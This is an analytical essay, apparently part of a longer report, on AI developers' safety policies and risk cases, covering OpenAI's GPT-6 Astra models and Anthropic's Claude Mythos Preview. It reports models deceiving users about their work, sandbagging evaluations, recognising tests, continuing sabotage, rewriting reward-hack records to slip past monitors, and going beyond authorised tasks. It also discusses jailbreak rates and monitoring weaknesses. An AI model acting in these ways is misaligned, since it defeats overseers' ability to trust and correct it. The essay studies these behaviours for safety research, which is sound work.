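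The rewrite also separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic moved the most demanding safeguards, including security against theft of the weights by well-resourced attackers, to the industry recommendations. Those recommendations no longer list fixed safeguards for each future level, an approach Anthropic had come to regard as too rigid. Under them, a developer should instead present a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely.

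At the AI research threshold, this argument would have to cover users backed by major states and malicious insiders as senior as the chief executive. It would also have to show that the models had not acquired dangerous goals in training, or were unlikely for some other reason to cause a catastrophe on their own. Where sabotage is merely plausible, the recommendations still allow a fairly simple case that relies heavily on what a model cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the recommendations call for the developer to add internal restrictions, monitoring and evidence about the model's propensities.

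Anthropic also committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must assess the overall risk from the company's public models and certain internal ones, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to risks that competitors already impose, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Outside review is required only if the report covers a model past the AI research threshold and its public version omits important information, or if the trust requests a review.

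### The promise to pause

The most disputed change was the removal of the commitment to pause. Anthropic began its explanation by saying it had hoped that test evidence of a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models entered what it called a "zone of ambiguity", as Opus 4 had with biological weapons, and Anthropic's uncertainty weakened the case for rules that would bind everyone. Longer studies did not resolve the uncertainty, because more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended.

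Competition was the other main reason. Anthropic argued that if it paused while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and some of the safeguards expected at higher levels were beyond any single company. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which considers security against top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and thinks achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies.

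Karnofsky was also concerned about incentives inside the company. Staff had a strong reason to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold if the opposite conclusion could force a pause lasting years. He expected them to assess risk more honestly once their findings could no longer force such a pause. He also thought safety goals drove work best when they were ambitious but achievable. He believed a commitment to pause unilaterally had never been a good idea, and he regretted that the original policy had given such a strong impression of making one.

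Critics accused Anthropic of dropping a binding promise. Williams and Freund report that many people had read the commitment as binding, that Anthropic had failed to correct them, and that some have since lost trust in its commitments. They also describe an escape clause, which in the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the clause to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

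The critics have the better case on the wording, because the commitment was in the opening sentence of the 2025 policy's summary and the exception was in a footnote. But Anthropic could revise the policy whenever its leadership and board agreed, so only the embarrassment of breaking the promise held the company to it. Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause.

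Williams and Freund were rather negative about the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. Had Anthropic kept the promise, it would have either fallen behind or used the escape clause, which would have rewarded it for arguing that its models added little risk. They preferred that it drop the promise openly and publish more about its reasoning. But they expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible sign of danger, and they doubted that people would react the same way to a report in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptable but defended the release. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more transparent.

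Anthropic's default used to be strict requirements for future safeguards, which it could relax if its rivals did not adopt similar ones. Its default requirements are now weaker, but it promises more in particular circumstances. It will delay development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a model past the AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. That delay lasts until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures and its own are worse. It can still choose to pause in other cases.

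### A threshold of doubled progress

Both promises to delay apply only once a model crosses, or is about to cross, the AI research threshold, which Anthropic says "has proven difficult to operationalize". The current definition comes from version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and appears to have still been the latest version in early October.

A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. Anthropic will also consider the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the rate it would otherwise expect, and double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. Automated research must also plausibly be responsible for much of the doubling, so that the trend would probably lead to still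 greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so their combined effect grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate, because twice the research effort may yield less than twice the progress. The median estimate that Opus 4.6 had raised productivity by 100% would therefore not show that the rate had doubled, even if it was accurate.

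The July revision also addressed cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. If progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI tools, but the tools keep it at the old rate, the threshold is not met, even though the tools are responsible for half the progress. Anthropic reasons that progress might well continue steadily at that rate, whereas the threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement.

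The doubling test describes the danger reasonably well, and it covers the case that METR found missing from Anthropic's argument about Opus 4.6, in which AI speeds up research without replacing researchers. But it measures the effect of a model's work, which may appear only after the model has been used for some time. Anthropic can act sooner if it expects a doubling, but would then be relying on a forecast.

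METR had advised Anthropic to report earlier indicators, such as algorithmic efficiency over time and spending on different research inputs. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose a broader set of measures because capability benchmarks may not reflect how far AI is automating research in practice. They also want to know whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety work, and whether people can still oversee the results. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR offers to work with developers to measure how much automation is accelerating progress inside their companies.

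In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, compared with less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of progress. These findings are compatible, because if 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). On the same assumptions, Claude would have to lead 50% of the work to double the speed. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it does not lead, or smaller, because experiments still have to wait for computing power.

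Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. In its scaling policy, Anthropic anticipates that AI systems may be doing much of the analysis behind risk assessments by the time a model reaches the AI research threshold. It recommends that developers then consider carefully whether those systems could have manipulated the evidence.

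## GPT-6 Astra and the end of the inability argument in cybersecurity

OpenAI gave up the claim of inability in cybersecurity because a model had demonstrated the ability, whereas developers first gave it up in biology and AI research because their evidence had become inconclusive. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, its forthcoming flagship model, could find unknown flaws in well-protected software and turn them into working attacks. Two days later it began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra, and it needed a reason other than inability to think the release was safe.

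### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI grades dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, a policy it first published in December 2023. Two levels, High and Critical, call for special safeguards. The cybersecurity definitions of both refer to zero-day exploits, which are working attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. OpenAI rates a model High if it can develop such exploits for breaking remotely into well-defended systems, or if it can meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions aimed at real-world effects in companies or industrial sites.

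OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach Critical. The first is to find and develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. A model can therefore reach High by helping skilled attackers, but to reach Critical it must be able to work without them. Even High is far above the apprentice level that the UK safety-case template used as its limit.

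The framework requires adequate safeguards for a High model before release. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, because a model that can break into hardened systems on its own might do so from inside the company training it.

### Seven months from High to Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, as a precaution, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It had already been planning for each new model as though it might reach that level. Later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, stayed at High.

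Astra was the first model to raise doubts about the higher level, Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reported that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical, based on expert assessments and tests over the previous few days. Anthropic had used almost the same words about Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new, stricter security requirements, and continued testing.

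The doubt lasted 25 days, and by 1 September OpenAI believed that Astra met the Critical threshold. It published some of the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known vulnerabilities. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* gives GPT-5.6 Sol's score as 78.5%. It also reports that Astra solved 88% of SRE-Bench tasks on the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for Sol. In these tasks, a model has to work out how a program functions without seeing its source code.

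A perfect score on known vulnerabilities is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because the solutions may have been in the model's training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra got its own code to run far more often than Sol did and used much less text to do it. It also found two unreported flaws and used them in its attack.

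Experts then tried Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built a complete chain of exploits that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a particular file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control of the machine.

These results are much stronger evidence than the scores that developers used to cite for inability. Astra could hardly have memorised a flaw that nobody had published, and the results don't depend on perfect elicitation, as a claim of inability would. The published examples still fall somewhat short of the definition, which refers to "many" systems and every level of severity, but OpenAI also had private benchmarks and may have had further examples. If OpenAI read its own definition generously, it erred on the side of caution.

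A similar warning had come in April 2026, when AISI reported that another company's model, Claude Mythos Preview, had finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step network attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version finished it in 6 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement. The 95% intervals run from about 7% to 65% for the earlier version and from 26% to 88% for the later one, and two equally good versions with a success rate near one half would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. But the exact rate hardly matters for an inability argument, because one complete run refutes the claim that a model cannot do it. An attacker who can retry would need three or four attempts on average at the lower rate and about two at the higher. These runs took place on a practice network rather than a hardened real-world target, so they are stronger evidence about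 High than about Critical.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents acted on real outside systems during tests, and developers paused some cyber evaluations, so measuring a dangerous ability had itself become hazardous. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the company's own incident and the early findings on Astra as two separate reasons to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training. OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and delayed a large run for later versions of Astra until 28 August.

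### Refusals, restricted access and security

An evaluator who tests for inability can assume the worst about both the user and the model. Once the model is capable of serious harm, its developer has to address the risk from each. OpenAI said Astra could cause serious harm if malicious people used it or if it took harmful actions that nobody had authorised.

OpenAI relied first on refusals to guard against malicious users. According to Engadget, OpenAI built the public version to refuse advanced cybersecurity tasks. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI made the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that looked risky.

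The comparison slightly overstates Astra's advantage over earlier models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI generated the prompts for its fixed jailbreak tests to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. To check that Astra had not merely learned to recognise familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model kept out of training.

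The 91.5% figure is also hard to convert into a probability of misuse. If an attacker tried eight such jailbreaks and each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would work 51% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because many jailbreaks fail for the same reason and a persistent attacker learns from each failure. The public product also has classifiers that block some of what gets past the model's own refusals. OpenAI ran a second, more realistic test in which the attacker adapted over several turns and the model passed only if it withstood every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models, though the test becomes harder as the number of attempts grows.

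The next protection was restricted access. At launch, a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI planned to extend this to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Everyone else would get the more restrictive version. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations received that version first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow within days.

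OpenAI ran the published V8 tests with Daybreak Blue access, so the scores measure what approved defenders could do with Astra. The public could do less with it, as long as the refusals held. OpenAI warned that its safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security and tasks unrelated to security.

OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of Astra and limited who could reach them, because neither refusals nor restricted access would stop a thief who had the weights. It also monitored the model for unauthorised actions and kept its riskier work in more isolated environments.

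For the second route to harm, OpenAI needed evidence about what Astra was inclined to do. It gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol extremely hard hacking exercises in a simulated environment where attacking the surrounding infrastructure was an easier way to succeed. Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

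Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of limitations, which now includes the caution that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". A result from AISI later in the month supports this caution. AISI found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised simulated supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on (Mint, *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*). With OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3% (The Next Web, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*).

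OpenAI counted attempts, while AISI counted completed attacks, which may partly explain why AISI's finding seems to contradict OpenAI's claim that Astra was its best-aligned model. A more capable model will complete more of the attacks it starts, so part of the increase may come from skill. Real attacks would harm their victims whatever the cause of the increase, and a developer cannot assess propensity without also considering ability, because a bad inclination that did little damage in Sol could do a great deal in Astra.

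### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October as planned. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking back. According to Mint, it sometimes used external tools when this was unsafe.

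Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to users. Jain described a trade-off with what OpenAI calls model laziness, the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. A model that stops at the first obstacle will seldom overstep its instructions. If OpenAI trains it to persist, it may look for ways around obstacles, including deliberate restrictions.

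OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra because of what the model tended to do, so a dangerous-capability evaluation would not have helped with the decision. OpenAI had released a model rated Critical only weeks earlier, so a Critical rating evidently did not prevent release if the safeguards were good enough.

The episode is some evidence that a company will act on propensity even when it has a launch date and a product waiting. Propensity tests are also most reliable in a case like this one, because a model that repeatedly exceeds its permission plainly has a problem, whereas good behaviour in the same tests would not show how it behaves elsewhere. But outsiders could not check the decision as they could a capability threshold. Anyone can compare the published exploits with OpenAI's public definition of Critical. Jain's "bar" had no comparable definition, so nobody outside the company could tell how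 far GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short or what a later model would have to do to meet it.

### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an outside company, lists GPT-6.2 Astra under the same date. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI set up stronger safeguards during the interval of nearly two months.

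OpenAI did not claim that GPT-6.2 Astra lacked dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's assessment, which rated the model Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. It was also OpenAI's first publicly released model to reach High in AI self-improvement. The release appears to have rested on OpenAI's statement that it had applied its strongest safeguards yet, and on the model performing about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations.

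If that is the reasoning, the standard for alignment was the behaviour of a model already on sale. This is a sensible minimum, since replacing one model with another that behaves equally well should not add much risk from bad behaviour. But the standard is weaker if the new model is more capable, because the same rate of misbehaviour can then do more harm. Mowshowitz has a different objection. He expects evaluations to become more misleading over time and the challenge to grow, so he thinks similar scores mean that OpenAI is falling behind. OpenAI itself found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, which gives his worry some support.

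OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when it reported on its work. This resembles one of the faults for which the company had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have found the fault milder in the new model, or thought that the stronger safeguards made up for it. A comparison with GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that failed, would be more informative than one with GPT-6 Astra.

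OpenAI found that its model had become less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted the point at which the model refuses high-risk requests, which Mowshowitz considers a partial remedy. Gray Swan's attackers got past the safeguards on biological weapons in 2.9% of attempts, about half the rate for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and past those on chemical weapons in 1.4%, about a quarter of Neon's rate. The comparison is reassuring, but it doesn't cover cyberattacks.

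PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reported with alarm that OpenAI had put on general sale cyber abilities comparable to those it had restricted to vetted security teams two weeks earlier. It concluded that banks must assume attackers have the same tools as their defenders. This conclusion doesn't account for the requests the model refuses. OpenAI planned to give a version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests only to a small group with separate approval, under the name Daybreak Red. An ordinary customer would therefore buy much the same ability with stricter limits on its use. PYMNTS is right about what happens if those limits fail, because the ability behind them is no longer weak, and a bank would be wise to plan for that failure.

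### Shlegeris's forecast

In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". The article seems to date from January 2025, because it mentions a recent statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which he made that month. The predicted year would then have ended in January 2026.

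An inability argument can fail because the developer can no longer support it or because the model turns out to have the ability. In the first sense, Shlegeris's prediction about biology came true months before his deadline. Anthropic could no longer rule out its threshold for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI took a similar step in July. In cybersecurity, the argument failed about a month after his deadline, when OpenAI began treating its models as High in February 2026. Anthropic conceded that same month that it was struggling to rule out automated AI research.

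Transformer understood the prediction in the second sense, that models would be able to take dangerous actions. Read this way, the prediction got its clearest confirmation in cybersecurity with Astra, about eight months late. That is still a good result for a forecast about a whole field of technology, and anyone who had planned by it would have been better prepared than someone who expected capability tests to keep settling the matter.

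The forecast was too sweeping in one way, because developers continued to make inability arguments about weaker models and higher thresholds. In November 2026 OpenAI still placed GPT-6.2 Astra below Critical in biology, but it had started preparing for a model to cross that threshold. OpenAI's own tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, but an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. SecureBio found gains on some tests and losses on others.

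Mowshowitz suspects that the model noticed the tests and held back. He offers this reading only as the best fit to the data, and different tasks could also explain the disagreement. But OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra, when told to underperform in an evaluation, could do so without being caught. That experiment doesn't suggest that the model would do this unprompted, but it makes a low score harder to trust.

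Critical is OpenAI's top level, so the company has no higher threshold left to test for in cybersecurity, whereas Anthropic still had one in biology with Claude Opus 4. Mowshowitz suggests that OpenAI should perhaps add another. Outside evaluators continued to measure progress without one. AISI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier in cybersecurity, while the security company Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

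### A threshold as a trigger

Someone who supports capability thresholds can reply that the framework worked as intended. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as a guide for identifying progress in capability and planning how to respond, and it contains no promise that models would stay weak. In response to Astra's test results, the company paused work that was not secure enough, delayed parts of the model's development and release, improved its refusals and restricted access to the most dangerous functions.

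This is largely right. Without a threshold defined years in advance, OpenAI would have had to decide in the middle of a launch how much ability was too much, with strong commercial reasons to set the limit somewhere above Astra. The results also helped outsiders hold OpenAI to account, because even though few people could judge for themselves whether Astra was dangerous, anyone could ask what OpenAI was going to do about a model it had itself called Critical.

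The warning came rather late. The framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, but OpenAI could learn that Astra might be one only by testing it after much of that development had taken place. The pause implies that some internal work on Astra did not meet the stricter requirements on 7 August. The High threshold was supposed to provide an earlier warning, and it did give OpenAI seven months to prepare, but the company was still strengthening Astra's protections in the weeks before release.

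The threshold also did not define when those protections were good enough. OpenAI began releasing Astra 27 days after first suspecting that it was Critical, having decided for itself that the remaining risk was low enough. Lawrence Chan of METR had told Transformer that the safety argument would change from saying that a model cannot do dangerous things to saying that it cannot do them under very close supervision. He thought the industry was "not at all" ready to test such claims. OpenAI's tests of refusals and conduct were far more extensive than anything available when he spoke, but none had a pass mark as clear as the definition of Critical.

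On 28 September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. This would address the problem of timing, because a developer would have to argue that the next stage of training was safe before starting it, instead of testing the result afterwards. If the run began with a model like Astra, the developer could not rely on inability in cybersecurity at any point. It would need to show that the people and systems around the model could prevent serious harm, or that the model would not try to cause it. In biology, the developer might still use tests of the current model to argue that the next stage would remain below Critical, if the margin was wide enough to allow for a sudden improvement.

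The value of safety cases for training would depend largely on who had to be convinced by them. OpenAI itself decided that Astra's safeguards were sufficient and that GPT-6.1 Astra was not good enough to release. Bloomberg reported in November that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems after another pause. If OpenAI also reviewed its own safety cases for training, outsiders would gain a written argument they could criticise, but the company would still decide whether the argument was good enough for training to continue.

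## Claude Mythos Preview and the attempt to argue from alignment

Five months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic tried to show that a highly capable model would not attempt serious harm. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated 7 April, is about Claude Mythos Preview, which the company used heavily in its own research and offered to a small group of customers. It covers harm from the model's own misaligned actions, but not honest mistakes or deliberate misuse by people.

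Anthropic could not argue that Mythos Preview was too weak to cause such harm. The company thought the model might be able to do every task the harm would require, given enough computing power, no monitoring, and the chance to fail and try again. Anthropic therefore needed evidence that the model would not try, or that someone would notice and stop it.

### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic described six ways in which a misaligned model could use its access inside the company to make a later catastrophe more likely. It could do deliberately poor work throughout safety research, or sabotage a few important experiments. It could plant security holes in Anthropic's code or corrupt the training data of future models. It could also copy its weights to an outside server, or run an unmonitored copy of itself on Anthropic's own machines. For each, Anthropic assessed how likely the model was to try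 and how likely the attempt was to get past monitoring and security.

Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that the model would not attempt any of the six. It judged the overall risk of significant harm "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, by almost every available measure, but said the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk so far. Both can be true, because staff gave the more reliable model harder work and supervised it less. If a new model misbehaved half as often per task but did ten times as many unsupervised tasks, it would cause five times as many incidents.

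The central step of the argument is to explain why Anthropic found no hidden goals. Either the model had none, it hid them, or the assessment never created the conditions in which they would appear. Anthropic thought the second explanation unlikely because its tests suggested that Mythos Preview was not good enough at keeping secrets or at reasoning without leaving traces in its written text. It could not rule out the third, since no assessment covers every situation a model will meet, but it was somewhat reassured by having watched the model do real work inside the company.

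The argument from alignment thus depends on a claim of inability. Anthropic's February risk report listed "Inability to undermine the alignment assessment" as one of its claims.

 

Anthropic's February version of that claim is narrower than developers' earlier claims about weapons or hacking. A model that can break into a network may still be bad at concealing its goals. But evaluators still have the problem of showing that they saw the model's best effort at concealment.

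### The evidence behind it

Some of the evidence predated the assessment. Anthropic had seen no sign of hidden goals in earlier models after long use, and it expected similar training to give similar results. It gave this reasoning less weight than before because Mythos Preview was a bigger advance over its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, than earlier models had been over theirs.

Anthropic also looked for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. An early version of Mythos Preview rated the tasks from 0 to 100 and gave none more than 18. Having a model judge its own training is an obvious weakness, but staff reviewed every task that scored above 5 and found nothing worrying. During training, automated monitors looked for reward hacks, which are tricks that earn the reward without doing the task properly. A key part of this system reliably caught about 90% of the hacks Anthropic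 tried on it. When Mythos Preview could repeatedly rewrite the records of hacks using feedback from the monitor, about 40% of those it worked on fell below the threshold for a serious alarm. Anthropic considered this test unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against the monitors.

The behavioural evidence came from automated audits, in which another model puts Mythos Preview into difficult scenarios, and from records of its real work. They revealed one worrying pattern: the model occasionally ignored instructions and common sense to get round technical obstacles. Anthropic's monitoring found it being dishonest about this or making its actions harder to notice in fewer than two in a million completions, not counting any cases the monitoring missed. All the severe incidents involved earlier versions, before some of the most effective changes to training.

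In one less favourable outside test, a partner organisation had an early version of Mythos Preview continue AI research in which small acts of sabotage had already begun. The model was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue the sabotage. Anthropic thought the result worth reporting, though the set-up was artificial because the testers had written the first acts of sabotage themselves.

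For the third kind of evidence, researchers suppressed the model's internal signals associated with recognising a test and checked whether it then behaved worse. It became somewhat more willing to follow harmful instructions, but the effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. The method is useful because it doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself. But Anthropic acknowledged that it had no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose a model that behaved well only in tests, and it had not used the method in its most realistic audits.

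All this evidence would lose value if Anthropic had trained the model to do well on the assessment. The company said it had not trained directly on its alignment audits or monitors, and that it had designed the corrective training to differ from its tests. But a technical error had given the software that assigns rewards access to the model's written reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. A model rewarded partly for its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that looks good. Anthropic did not know how much this had affected Mythos Preview, and the same error had occurred in the training of Opus 4.6, which it used for comparison.

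### How likely the assessment was to catch a misaligned model

In a critique published on 31 July 2026, Alexa Pan of Redwood Research asked how likely the assessment would have been to detect a misaligned model if Anthropic had had one. A clean result means little if misaligned models usually pass too. Suppose that a model has a probability p of being dangerously misaligned before the assessment, that the assessment catches a share d of misaligned models, and that it never raises a false alarm. The probability that a model which passes is misaligned is then

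p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

The following figures are invented and start from a probability of 5%.

| Share of misaligned models caught | Probability of misalignment after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 98% | 0.1% |

When an assessment that catches one misaligned model in ten finds nothing, the estimated probability of misalignment hardly changes, however many tests the assessment contains. The new estimate also depends on the initial one. With a detection rate of 50%, finding nothing lowers an initial estimate of 0.5% to about 0.25%, and one of 30% to about 18%. Two people can therefore agree about the quality of the assessment and still disagree about whether the model is safe.

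The most direct evidence about the detection rate comes from model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to test their methods. Anthropic had tested its auditing methods this way four times. The audits succeeded in the first three tests and failed in the most recent, in which the model introduced flaws into code only under conditions that the audit did not recreate. Anthropic's other monitoring detected both the harmful behaviour and the data used to train it into the model. Anthropic considered the failure consistent with its view that an audit may miss rare behaviour.

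Three successes in four suggest a detection rate of 75%, which would reduce the invented 5% to 1.3%. But the 95% interval for such a small sample runs from about 19% to 99%, so the result could range from about 4% to less than 0.1%. Even that range holds only if the exercises resembled the real problem. The earlier ones used weaker models, and only one of them involved extensive work by researchers to make the misalignment hard to find. A misaligned Mythos Preview might have been harder to catch, or it might have been easier if its misalignment had arisen by accident and it had never learned to hide it.

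Anthropic distinguishes between broad misalignment, where a model pursues a bad goal in most situations, and narrow misalignment, where it misbehaves only in rare circumstances. Anthropic considers the broad kind more dangerous, since such a model could take small steps in many places towards the same end. Such a model would also have many chances to give itself away, while a narrowly misaligned one might pass because it behaved well in nearly every situation the auditors tried. The assessment therefore supports Anthropic's moderate confidence that the model has no general hidden plan, but gives weaker support for ruling out every kind of bad behaviour.

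### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can lower the detection rate without anyone noticing. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested in about 29% of behavioural-testing transcripts without writing this down. Researchers found this only by examining the model's internal activity.

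Recognising an assessment matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and a misaligned model has more reason than an aligned one to change. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an assessment catches 90% of misaligned models that do not recognise it and 10% of those that do. If half of all misaligned models recognise it, the overall detection rate is 50%. If they all do, the rate is 10%, and a clean result lowers the probability of misalignment only from 5% to 4.5%. Measuring the average effect of awareness on ordinary models would not reveal this problem. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* similarly argues, about a later Anthropic assessment, that awareness undermines the evidence much more if the model is dangerously misaligned.

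In April, Anthropic relied mainly on its record of the model's real work, which it considered immune to the problem of the model recognising tests. This record is largely convincing for everyday tasks. But everyday work may rarely present the unusual opportunities in which a misaligned model would act, and for those situations Anthropic had to rely on audits that the model might recognise.

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, can undermine an argument from alignment as well as one from inability. Anthropic used Mythos Preview's low scores on tests of concealment as evidence that its good conduct was genuine, but that inference fails if the model was not trying to do well on those tests.

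In one of those tests, SHADE-Arena, a model must do a secret second task alongside its official one without a monitor noticing. When reasoning at length, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about zero for earlier models. Anthropic tried to improve the score with better prompts and tested a version trained to comply with harmful requests, which did slightly worse. It did not fine-tune the model for the task, because training it to evade the monitor would have produced an unrealistically high score. Without that fine-tuning, Anthropic could not rule out sandbagging.

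Anthropic thought sandbagging was unlikely because the scores fitted a plausible trend from earlier models, which would have been difficult to fake. However, Mythos Preview did worse than the weaker Opus 4.6 on two other tests of covert ability. Anthropic called this surprising and offered innocent explanations based on the transcripts. In one case, during a test of AI research, the model clearly underperformed on purpose. It had several solutions that were unfairly good and submitted a worse one to look less suspicious. This shows that the model sometimes considered how a score would look, though a single case doesn't establish a general strategy.

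A model can deliberately underperform without having ambitious goals. OpenAI disclosed that Astra consistently did worse on safety and alignment tasks than on capabilities tasks. In November 2026, Pan wrote on Redwood Research's blog that this was concerning but that ambitious goals were unlikely to be the cause. The motive matters less when interpreting a test score, because an ability the model held back for a trivial reason is still missing from the result.

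### What Anthropic conceded in August

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers Mythos 5 and a more capable internal model, and sets out the argument as eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about. A third is that the expected harm from unknown severe misalignment is low if the misalignment depends on context. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic acknowledges many of the other claims would fail if the first were false. He thinks the first is probably true for now, though he doubts some of the evidence for it.

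Anthropic lists as limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities, and recognise tests more often, than it believes. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic also admitted that its measures of evaluation awareness were imperfect and that models might understand their monitoring better than researchers thought. A model might underperform on a dangerous-capability test because a person had told it to, or by its own choice, perhaps to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce its monitoring. Anthropic planned to make its tests more realistic, partly by basing them on real internal transcripts, and to maintain separate arguments that do not need realistic tests, such as those based on monitoring in deployment.

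Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low". According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought its claims supported the lower rating but chose the higher one because it had become less certain. This seems right, since the chance of a mistake in an argument can easily exceed the risk calculated from it. If a developer calculates a risk of 0.1%, but thinks there is a 5% chance that its reasoning is wrong and the risk is actually 10%, the total risk is about 0.6%.

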